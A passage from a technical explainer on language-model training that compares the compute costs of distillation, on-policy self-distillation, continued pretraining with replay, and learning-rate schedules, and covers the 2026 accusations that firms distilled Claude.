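| None | The teacher and its stored probabilities already exist | 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 36 billion |
| Running it | The teacher exists, but has to process the student's text | 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 88 billion |
| Training it | The developer trains a teacher and stores its probabilities for reuse | 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 700 billion |
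| Both | The developer trains a teacher and runs it for a single student | 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 750 billion |

(Busbridge and colleagues count attention more exactly, which matters in small models, so these totals are approximate.)

To beat ordinary training in the bottom row, distillation would have to reach a lower loss with 36 billion tokens than ordinary training reaches with 750 billion. According to the fitted formulas, ordinary training always gives the lower loss when the budget includes the teacher's training, even if the developer picks the best possible teacher. A developer who wants one model and has no teacher is therefore better off training the model directly.

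Distillation takes less compute per student when many students share the teacher. If twenty students of this size shared it, each would account for a twentieth of the teacher's training compute, and the total per student would drop from 8.2 × 10²¹ to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The teacher's training also adds no extra compute when the developer needs the teacher anyway. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones for customers. These companies built the large model to sell, so distilling it adds only the compute needed to run it.

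Even if the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation loses its advantage over ordinary training once the student has enough tokens or compute. With unlimited data, ordinary training reaches the lowest loss possible for a model of the student's size, while distillation does so only with an ideal teacher. Larger students need more tokens or compute before ordinary training catches up. This may explain why earlier reports disagreed. Distillation during pretraining improved Google's Gemma models and Apple's models, while another group reported in 2024 that distillation produced worse models than ordinary training.

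The team trained only on English web text and measured loss, not scores on reasoning or coding tests. The constants would probably differ for other data, but a different dataset seems unlikely to make it worth training a teacher that is used only once.

### The capacity gap

The formula also predicts that a teacher can be too good. A better teacher gives the student a better target, but it also increases the penalty G. To use made-up numbers, a teacher with a loss of 2.6 might have a G of 0.20 and produce a student with a loss of 2.80. Improving the teacher to 2.4 might raise G to 0.35, and the student would improve to 2.75. Improving the teacher again to 2.2 might raise G to 0.65, and the student's loss would be 2.85, worse than with either of the weaker teachers.

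Researchers call this the capacity gap. Apple's team observed it when it paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. As the teachers got better, the divergence between the students' and teachers' probabilities rose steadily, until the students could no longer benefit.

In Busbridge and colleagues' formula, the capacity gap depends on the teacher's loss compared with what the student could reach on its own. The student's loss depends on its data as well as its size. So a developer who runs into the gap can choose a weaker teacher or give the student more tokens. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a developer could work out the best teacher's size from the student's size alone, and tested this on students made by removing parameters from their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues find that a rule based on size is a special case, which holds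 when every teacher gets the compute-optimal amount of training.

Li and colleagues found a different problem in on-policy distillation, where a 7-billion-parameter teacher failed because it had nothing new to teach.

### Training a model to match a stronger version of itself

Some student models in Apple's experiments reached a lower loss than their teachers. The formula for student loss can't reproduce this because it adds only positive terms to the teacher's loss. But some of the teachers were smaller than their students, and beating a weak teacher doesn't make a student better than the best existing model. Merging specialists, as in DeepSeek-V4, can produce a student that is better overall than any one of its teachers, but the new ability in each area comes from the RL that trained the specialist. A developer that already has the world's best model can't improve it by copying a teacher.

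One way around this is to use the best model, with some temporary help, as its own teacher:

1. Give the model help that it won't have in normal use, such as a search through many possible answers, more time to think, or extra information.
2. Record the better answers or probabilities that it produces with the help.
3. Train the model to produce them without the help.
4. Apply the same help to the improved model and repeat.

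The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. Its neural network suggested moves, a search program looked ahead from each suggestion, and the network was then trained to suggest the moves the search picked. The improved network made the next search stronger. The rules of Go determined the winner of each game, so errors couldn't build up undetected.

For a language model, you can write down what ideal help would do. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y, and let the reward R(y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The ideal stronger version is:

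π*(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The ideal teacher multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, whose size is controlled by a constant β, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 1, a model that solves a problem 20% of the time would rise to 40% after one perfect round, then 65%, then 83%. But a model that never produces a correct answer stays at zero however many rounds it goes through, because there's nothing to multiply. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a single problem with a right-or-wrong reward, that training towards this ideal teacher moves the weights in the same direction as RL on the same reward. The practical question is whether any real form of help comes close to the ideal.

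### On-Policy Self-Distillation

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) describes On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a method that gives the teacher worked solutions as help. The researchers tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can either answer directly or write out long reasoning first, in "thinking mode". The student answers a mathematics problem directly, and training uses only the first 1,024 tokens of its attempt. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model, with thinking mode on and the reference solution in its prompt. It computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in the student's attempt.

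Training then reduces the forward KL between the two models, with a cap on each token's contribution. Without the cap, stylistic words, such as the connectives in a piece of reasoning, would dominate the training, because the models differ far more on them than on numbers and operators.

The researchers compared OPSD with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of RL. GRPO samples several attempts at a problem and rewards each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. When all the attempts succeed or all fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. This happened with most groups in their data.

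The conference abstract of *Self-Distilled Reasoner* reports that OPSD is 4 to 8 times as token-efficient as GRPO. The current version's abstract no longer includes this figure, but the paper's settings imply a much larger difference in how much text each method may generate. OPSD uses one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO uses eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

OPSD saves less compute than its token counts suggest, because each update takes longer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the method, cites a measurement at equal budgets in which one OPSD update on Qwen3-8B took 20.6 seconds and one GRPO update took 11.2. OPSD can still finish sooner because it needs fewer updates.

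OPSD's advantage over GRPO was larger for the smaller model. Averaged over three mathematics competitions, OPSD raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO raised it to only 37.7%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, OPSD raised the score from 61.8% to 64.8% and GRPO raised it to 64.0%. These scores are from each method's best checkpoint. At the end of its 100 updates, OPSD's 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.4%, slightly below GRPO's best.

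Adhinarta and colleagues then tested whether the solutions were responsible. They repeated the training with the right solution in the teacher's prompt, with no solution, and with the solution to a different problem. They also turned the teacher's thinking mode off. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average scores on the same three competitions:

| Teacher used in training | Student answers directly | Student uses thinking mode |
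|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Thinking, right solution | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| Thinking, no solution | 44.6% | 65.3% |
| Thinking, wrong problem's solution | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| Not thinking, right solution | 19.5% | 64.6% |

Removing the solution made the student better at answering directly. Turning off the teacher's thinking mode eliminated the improvement. The students had learned to write long reasoning even with thinking mode off, and some even wrote the tag that closes a stretch of thinking when none was open. Their answers were roughly three to six times as long as before. Ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions scored higher still, at 50.0%.

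So OPSD mostly transferred an ability from the model's thinking mode to its non-thinking mode. The original model already scored 63.1% in thinking mode, and no version of the training raised that score by more than about two points. OPSD is still useful for getting better answers with thinking mode off, but it didn't produce a model much better than the original in thinking mode.

A related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), did worse than GRPO on new problems. SDPO gives the teacher error messages from running the student's code, or a successful attempt at the same problem. In its original evaluation, SDPO scored 48.8% against GRPO's 41.2% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, but the models were trained and tested on the same problems with different test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half.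 On the unseen half, GRPO raised three models' scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9.

On Qwen3-8B, the direction of GRPO's first update had a small positive similarity to the direction that would raise rewards on unseen problems, while OPSD's and SDPO's had negative similarity. The self-distillation updates were very consistent from run to run, so more data wouldn't have fixed the negative similarity, and the teachers used in practice aren't close to the ideal teacher.

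This is strong evidence against these two recipes, but it covers only models of up to 14 billion parameters from two families. Giving the teacher better-chosen information may work. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that OPSD combined with GRPO beats matched GRPO when the teacher gets the most effective kind of information. But some of the information it tests comes from successful attempts by separate expert models, so part of the help comes from outside the model.

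### What limits repeated rounds

In OPSD, the teacher stays frozen at its starting point while the student improves, so the student's target never gets better and the gains shrink as the student approaches it. Updating the teacher too can improve the target, but the teacher then picks up the student's mistakes and passes them back. Robert and Qader describe two compromises. A developer can make the teacher a slow-moving average of the student's weights, or replace the teacher only after the student's rewards have risen. It isn't yet clear how reliably either works, and the failures reported so far appear after several hundred updates, so a short experiment can miss them.

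Repeated rounds also narrow the range of solutions. In one result the review cites, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. If the example shown to the teacher comes from the student's own successes, it's usually of the most common kind. Training then reinforces that kind until the rare solutions disappear, although they might have been useful in a later round.

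The extra information can also remove useful habits. A teacher with the answer in its prompt rarely needs to write "wait" or recheck a step, so it gives such words low probability and the student stops using them. But the student won't have the answer later, and it needs to hesitate and recheck to catch its own mistakes. Another study in the review found that self-distillation with extra information lowered scores by up to 17% for models that already reason at length.

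The review proposes that the information should be something the student could work out for itself. In one comparison, critiques that corrected only the wrong steps in the student's attempt beat full reference solutions by 5.27 points, but a separate model had to write them. Most of these studies are recent preprints on small models, so the proposed rule is only a reasonable guess.

A loop like this can improve the best model if each round adds reliable information the model didn't already have, such as the result of a game or a program that passes its tests. If the model's own evaluations are the only check on the teacher, there's no good reason to expect later rounds to be better than earlier ones.

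### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer that's behind has an easier option, because someone else has already paid to train a stronger teacher. This approach looked less promising in 2023 than it does now. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had barely improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. They had copied ChatGPT's style much more than its ability, and the researchers concluded that open developers needed better base models.

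That finding is now mostly out of date. It predates models that write out long reasoning, and the training examples gave the students answers with little of the reasoning behind them. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on another model's full reasoning, the student gained real mathematical ability, not just a style. But the student started as a thoroughly pretrained base model, so the point about base models still holds.

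The debate about distillation now covers whether developers have permission to distill a model, as well as what distillation can achieve. In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the accusation in February 2026 in a memo to a US House committee. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.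 Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

DeepSeek answered the 2025 accusation in its published exchanges with the referees of its R1 paper in *Nature*. It said that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model's web data would have included text written by other AI systems. That reply doesn't cover the accusations about Claude, which concern later activity.

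Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and outsiders can't check them. They also count exchanges rather than measure the effect on any model. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is probably generous, all 16 million exchanges would come to 160 billion tokens, about 1% of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. That's too little to replace pretraining, but it's more than the 100 billion tokens Olmo 3 used for mid-training, so it could matter a lot for coding or tool use. DeepSeek's share would be 1.5 billion tokens from 150,000 exchanges, fewer than half the 400,000 prompts that Thinking Machines Lab used for its small model. That seems unlikely to have been decisive for a model of DeepSeek's size, although a small set of well-chosen examples could still have helped.

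As DeepSeek describes it, the merging stage of DeepSeek-V4 needs more than the teacher's text, so it couldn't have used Claude as a teacher.

### What a four-month lag can show

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. Although this gap isn't necessarily a measure of distillation, it is plenty of time to copy some of a new model's abilities. A rival can start collecting the model's answers on the day it comes out, and Olmo 3's post-training took only nine days.

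But four months is also long enough to pretrain a model from scratch. The pretraining runs for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Apertus each took about two to three months. A developer could see what a closed model can do, or read the published research behind it, and train its own version without distillation. The lag also reflects differences in chips, data and staff, and EconoTimes points out that the 2026 disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector. Open models and models accused of distillation also aren't the same group.

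The lag shows that closed developers can't keep a general lead in ability for very long, however the others catch up. But the followers might still depend on the leaders to keep improving. If they mostly copy, they should slow down when the leaders do and rarely be first to a new ability. If they mostly do their own research, losing access to closed models should hardly change the lag. We can't tell these cases apart from the average lag, but we might be able to from how the lag changed after a large developer tightened access.

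## How close does continued pretraining come to retraining on all the data?

Unlike distillation, continued pretraining requires only new text, not a better model to learn from, so even the developer of the best model can use it. The standard for judging it is full retraining, which means training from random weights on the old and new data together. In the best-known tests, continued models came within 0.02 of retrained ones on average loss, and updating them took at most half as much compute. But some of the individual differences were larger than the average, and the tested models had far less training than current ones.

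### Why a finished model is hard to resume

By the end of pretraining, the learning rate has usually fallen to a tenth of its peak or lower. If a developer continues training at that rate, the weights change too little for the model to learn much from text that is very different from the old data.

Raising the learning rate again makes the model worse at first, even when the data stay the same. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) took a 405-million-parameter model trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and trained it on the Pile again. Returning to the original peak rate raised the loss by up to 0.1, and doubling the peak raised it by up to 0.2. When they returned to the original peak and switched to SlimPajama, a newer English collection, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.35. The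 higher rate therefore seems to cause part of this increase, and the change of text the rest.

Training on new text also overwrites what the model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Each update makes the current text more probable and does nothing to protect older knowledge. After 200 billion tokens of German with no English mixed in, the same model's loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56. A model trained only on German had a loss of 3.97, so the English-trained model lost about three-quarters of its advantage.

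### Re-warming, re-decaying and replay

The standard remedy comes from two papers by overlapping teams, mostly in Montreal. Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, worked out how to handle the learning rate, and Ibrahim and colleagues added replay. The full recipe has four steps:

1. Load the latest checkpoint. Gupta and colleagues also tried two earlier ones, in case a less settled model learned faster, but neither helped.
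2. Re-warm the learning rate by raising it to about its original peak over the first 1% or so of the new run.
3. Re-decay it along a cosine curve, so that it reaches a tenth of the peak when the new data run out.
4. Throughout the run, replace some of the new data with old data.

After the warm-up, the learning rate η follows this formula:

η = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) × (1 + cos πs)

Here s goes from 0 at the end of the warm-up to 1 at the end of the run. Both teams used a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a minimum of 3 × 10⁻⁵ by default, which gives 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ at s = 0.5.

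The length of the warm-up hardly matters. Warm-ups lasting 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the run gave similar results after 50 billion tokens, although skipping the warm-up caused a brief spike in the loss. The peak learning rate matters more, because raising it makes the model learn more of the new data and forget more of the old.

Replay reduces the amount of new text in a run of fixed length. With 5% replay, a 300-billion-token run has 285 billion tokens of new text and 15 billion of old. A developer can instead keep all the new text and make the run longer, which takes more compute.

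Another option is to avoid re-warming by using what Ibrahim and colleagues call an infinite schedule, in which the learning rate stays constant after an early decline. To release a model, the developer copies the checkpoint and decays the rate on the copy. The next round of training starts from the undecayed original. On three successive 100-billion-token portions of SlimPajama, this worked about as well as repeated cosine cycles. All three portions had the same kind of text, though, so the test doesn't cover a change of language or subject. DeepSeek did something similar at a much larger scale, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. It took a pre-decay checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay, which made the model much better at code and preserved most of its ability in ordinary language.

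### The gap to full retraining

Gupta and colleagues took a 410-million-parameter Pythia model already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and continued training it on up to 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, without replaying any Pile data. Every model whose learning rate was re-warmed ended with a lower loss on SlimPajama than a model trained on SlimPajama from scratch. This shows that the earlier training was useful, but it doesn't measure the gap to full retraining because the comparison model wasn't trained on the Pile.

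Ibrahim and colleagues did measure it. They trained models from scratch on both datasets and compared them with continued models of the same size:

| Model and change of data | Training | Loss on old data | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million parameters, English to English | Continued, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | Continued, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Retrained on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
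| 405 million parameters, English to German | Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | Retrained on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 10 billion parameters, English to English | Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | Retrained on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

With replay, the average gap is 0.02 for English and zero for German. A gap of 0.02 means that the continued model typically gives the right token about 2% less probability. In the German experiment, even 1% replay lowered the loss on the Pile from 3.56 to 2.83.

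The continued models with replay are consistently better than the retrained ones on new data and worse on old data, a difference the averages don't show. For the 10-billion-parameter model, the gap on old data is 0.07. At the smaller size, 50% replay closed the gap on old data, but the model learned less of the new data than it did with lighter replay.

Continued pretraining matches retraining less closely on test scores than on loss. Across 13 benchmarks, the continued 10-billion-parameter model averaged 47.7% and the retrained one 48.0%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the continued model scored 28.8% and the retrained one 37.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so only the retrained model was clearly better than chance.

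The researchers suspect that limited training data caused this, and point to a later project that used their techniques without lowering its MMLU score. But both models trained on 600 billion tokens in total, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The later project also didn't compare its results with full retraining. With only one run of each kind, the nine-point difference might be partly due to chance, but it's a good reason not to assume that models with equal loss are equally capable.

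Continued pretraining saves compute only if the first model already exists. Retraining took 600 billion tokens for the two English datasets and 500 billion for English and German, while the updates took 300 billion and 200 billion. The totals are the same once you add the 300 billion tokens used to train the first model. A developer can also start from a model someone else paid to train, as Cursor did when it built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

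### When re-warming hurts

Nvidia's researchers, by contrast, got better results without re-warming the learning rate. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) took a 15-billion-parameter model that had trained on 8 trillion tokens and trained it on 300 billion more. The best schedule began at the final learning rate from pretraining, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and decayed to a hundredth of that. It averaged 55.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 54.8% to 55.1% for three schedules with a warm-up.

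This evidence against re-warming is weaker than it first appears. The highest rate they tried was 6.75 × 10⁻⁵, 15% of the original peak of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, so they never tested the full re-warming that Ibrahim and colleagues recommend. Almost all of the difference also comes from one benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems in Spanish, Japanese and Thai. The model without a warm-up scored 45.2% on it, and the others scored 41.5% to 42.5%. On the remaining three benchmarks, the four schedules average between 59.0% and 59.7%, and the best one includes a warm-up.

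Still, there are good reasons to expect the two setups to need different learning rates. In their English experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues doubled the amount of training, and all the added text except the replay came from a new collection. Parmar and colleagues added less than 4% to their model's training and mostly reused old data in different proportions, with only 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers from a new source. A high learning rate helps a model learn from a lot of unfamiliar text, but Parmar and colleagues' model saw little of it, and a high rate could disturb what the model had already learned from 8 trillion tokens. Gupta and colleagues' results hint at this too. A model with a constant learning rate did better than the re-warmed ones for the first 100 billion tokens on SlimPajama, then fell behind.

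The Nvidia recipe raised the model's average score from 48.9% to 56.1%, compared with 51.5% for continuing on the original mix of data. Part of the gain came from saving the questions and answers for the end, when the learning rate was low, as in mid-training. But Parmar and colleagues didn't train a comparison model from scratch, so we can't tell from their experiments how close the result came to full retraining.

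Developers still have no reliable formula for the right peak learning rate in continued pretraining. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) notes that they mostly choose the learning rate and batch size by rules of thumb, while scaling laws exist for setting both when training from scratch.

### Updating a model again and again

Suppose a developer collects an equal-sized batch of text each year for five years and wants an up-to-date model every year. Training on one batch takes one unit of compute.

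| Year | Retrain on everything | Continue on the new batch | Continue with 25% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 6.33 |

If new text makes up three-quarters of the mix, the run has to be 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 units long to get through one batch of it. In general, n years of retraining take n(n + 1)/2 units, while continued pretraining with a replay share of r takes 1 + (n − 1)/(1 − r). With 50% replay, continued pretraining would take nine units over five years.

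Continued pretraining saves compute only if the developer needs a current model every year. A developer who needs only the final model can wait and train once on all five batches, which takes five units, the same as continuing without replay. The calendar time saved also grows with each update. If a unit takes 30 days on the developer's cluster, the fifth update takes 150 days by retraining and 40 days by continuing with 25% replay.

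The most thorough test of repeated updates is *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a project by Apple and the University of Washington. The researchers collected 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it 113 times. In the larger version of the experiment, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens.

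Their best method on general web text took half of each month's tokens from the new crawl and the other half evenly from all earlier crawls. It also lowered the peak learning rate with each update. For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch, one for roughly every two years of data. The table gives each method's average loss minus that of the last of these models, which was trained on data from all the months, so lower is better.

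| Method | Total training tokens | Loss on older months | Loss on the current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, no replay | 440 billion | +0.082 | −0.011 |
| Continued, half replay, falling peaks | 440 billion | −0.002 | +0.016 |
| Continued, half replay, falling peaks | 220 billion | +0.025 | +0.055 |
| Retrained about every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | +0.037 |

With 440 billion tokens, the continued model practically matched retrained models on data from older months and did better on data from current months, using 2.6 times less compute. Its advantage on current months was partly because it was always up to date, while the latest retrained model could be almost two years old.

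Continued pretraining needed more tokens per model to match training from scratch. The last model trained from scratch was trained on 220 billion tokens, and a continued model with the same total was 0.025 worse on older months. The continued model matched it with twice as many tokens. Continued pretraining still took less compute overall because it didn't start again seven times.

Retraining also did slightly better on general ability. On 22 standard tests, the last retrained model averaged 50.6%, while the continued models averaged between 48.8% and 50.1%. The researchers suggest that starting with so much text from 2013 may have had a lasting effect. When they trained the 2013 model on all the other months at once, it averaged only 49.9%.

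The right amount of replay depended on the subject, so no single share will suit them all. Replay helped with mathematics questions and with the documentation of NumPy, a programming library from the mid-2000s, because older crawls had much useful text about them. It hurt performance on PyTorch, a library from 2016, and on the programming site Stack Overflow, where old answers go out of date.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues also found that the best fixed peak for re-warming was one-thirtieth of the first run's peak, and that higher peaks made every measure worse. They attribute this to their updates being much smaller and more frequent than those of Ibrahim and colleagues. The Nvidia result fits this explanation. The best peak seems to be high for a large batch of unfamiliar text and low for a small update.

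Replay may also help with the new material. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mixing in general web text lowers the loss when a model adapts to a small target dataset, and that models with four times as many parameters still need it. The experiments are small, with about 4 billion training tokens in the standard setup.

### Teaching a model a small set of facts

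Most facts appear many times in web data, which makes them easier to learn. In the *TiC-LM* experiments, models were often best at predicting facts from a given month of Wikipedia after training on crawls from several years later, even without replay. The researchers think the models picked up the facts from copies in the later crawls.

A company's internal handbook has no later copies, and it might say only once that "Maria Lopez runs the Lisbon office". After a single pass, a model may be a little better at continuing that sentence but still fail when asked who to call in Lisbon. Training on the handbook many times tends to make the model memorise the wording without making it much better at using the facts.

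Synthetic continued pretraining is meant to fix this by having a language model rewrite the small collection in many ways. It might turn the handbook into questions and answers, summaries, dialogues, and short essays about how two people or offices in it are connected. The developer then continues pretraining on the rewritten text, with some replay. Each fact appears in many sentences and in different orders, more as it would on the web.

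The extra compute is small. If a handbook has a million tokens and the rewriting produces 300 times as much text, training an 8-billion-parameter model on it takes about 6 × 8 billion × 300 million = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Qwen3-8B. The quality of the rewriting matters more, because the student will learn any mistake the rewriting model repeats. The method is also partly distillation, since the rewriting model can add its own knowledge, and a test has to separate that knowledge from what was in the documents.

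Some of Nvidia's results suggest that changing the form of the text helps. Adding questions and answers to the old data raised the average score from 51.5% to 53.4%, and saving them for the last 50 billion tokens raised it to 54.3%. The change in form may not explain the whole gain, because the questions may also have added new facts or practice with the benchmarks' format. Training on plain documents alone also left Thinking Machines Lab's company assistant unable to answer most questions about those documents.

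### Does long training make a model harder to change?

Developers now train small models on far more tokens than they used to, because extra training improves a model without making it more expensive to run. Two lines of research suggest that the extra training also makes the model harder to change later. One measures how much a model learns from new data, and the other measures how much it forgets during fine-tuning.

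Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments, including continued pretraining on code and mathematics. They found that this formula predicts the loss on the new data:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens in the first run, D₂ is the number in the continued run, and the other symbols are positive constants. A longer first run gives the model a better start, because it shrinks the D₁ factor. But it also weakens the exponent on D₂, so each new token helps less.

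The terms with D₁ combine into one factor, D₁^(−α₁ + α₃ ln D₂), whose exponent changes sign when ln D₂ = α₁/α₃. A longer first run lowers the final loss while D₂ is below that point but raises it once D₂ is above, where, according to the formula, starting from scratch is better. With made-up values of 0.1 for α₁ and 0.004 for α₃, the change would come at e²⁵, or about 72 billion new tokens.

The pattern persisted under two standard remedies, 25% replay and resuming training from a checkpoint before the learning rate decay. But the main fits use a base model with only 0.1 billion parameters, and Liew and Kato warn about applying the formula to extremely large numbers of tokens. The loss is also measured only on the new subject, so a model trained from scratch on code might catch up on code and still know much less about everything else.

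The better-known claim is that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of instruction tuning to pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier Allen Institute model with about a billion parameters. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before tuning, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

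Their explanation is that longer training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. They tested this on models with 15 to 90 million parameters by adding random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Fine-tuning gave similar results on several tasks. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduced the damage, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

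Two 2026 studies give evidence for the effect in small models and further explain its cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with a billion parameters each. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those fine-tuned at a higher learning rate had lost more of their general ability. They trace overtraining to learning rate decay during pretraining, which increases sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises when the weights change.

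*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports overtraining in 60-million-parameter models too, and finds that a training method that keeps sharpness low delays it. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay also improved the trade-off between learning and forgetting, even when they made the base model slightly worse.

If learning rate decay is the cause, the number of tokens might matter less than Springer and colleagues thought. In their OLMo-1B experiment, the later checkpoints had a lower learning rate as well as more training. They removed that difference in their small models by decaying the learning rate to zero in every run, and longer training still increased the damage. But a longer run on a cosine schedule also spends more updates at low learning rates, so this result doesn't rule out decay.

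It's much less clear whether the effect matters for large models. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In OLMo-1B, it appeared after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. If the threshold grows in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens. Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion, well past that point, and still improved a great deal with distillation and RL. So heavy pretraining doesn't prevent useful post-training, but Qwen3-8B might have done even better with a shorter run. Testing that would require fine-tuning its earlier checkpoints in the same way.

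## What does mid-training add before reinforcement learning?

Continued pretraining begins after the learning rate has fallen, so the developer has to decide whether to raise it again. Mid-training avoids that decision by changing the data during the original run, while the learning rate is still falling. The resulting base model usually gains more from reinforcement learning. Some of that gain comes from the falling learning rate and some from the data, so experiments have to separate the two effects.

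### A long constant stretch, then a short decay

A schedule called warmup-stable-decay (WSD) suits mid-training especially well. At update s, the learning rate η is:

η = η_max × s/W, for s < W (warm-up)

η = η_max, for W ≤ s < T (constant)

η = η_max × f(s − T), for T ≤ s ≤ S (decay)

The function f starts at 1 and falls towards zero. The learning rate of MiniCPM, a small Chinese model from 2024, stayed constant for a trillion tokens and then decayed over only 20 billion, according to Tu and colleagues' table of schedules. DeepSeek-V3's learning rate stayed constant for 10 trillion tokens and fell over the next 4.3 trillion.

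The loss falls slowly while the learning rate is constant, then drops sharply once the rate starts to decay. A toy model with a single weight w shows why. Suppose the loss is ½hw², a bowl that is steeper for larger h, and each update changes w by −η(hw + ε), where η is the learning rate. The noise ε, with variance σ², arises because each batch is a small sample of the text. At a constant rate, w keeps jumping around the bottom of the bowl without settling, which adds an average of about ησ²/4 to the loss. Cutting the rate to a tenth removes nine-tenths of that extra loss, and in a steep bowl this takes few updates.

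A low learning rate from the start wouldn't work, because a real model also has many shallow directions. In those, each update closes only a fraction ηh of the remaining distance, so progress needs a large η. The constant-rate phase makes that progress, and the decay then removes the noise in the steep directions.

The learning-rate decay can be short. According to Tu and colleagues, a 2024 study by Hägele and colleagues on models with 210 million parameters found that decaying over the last 10–20% of training beat a cosine schedule in runs of under 5 billion tokens. In 20-billion-token runs, decaying over the last 5% was enough to match the cosine schedule.

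With a constant learning rate, the developer also doesn't have to fix the length of the run in advance. Olmo 3 used a cosine schedule, which needs a set endpoint. The team planned the 7-billion-parameter version's schedule for 5 trillion tokens and then had to stretch its second half to extend the run to 5.93 trillion.

### Why the best data come last

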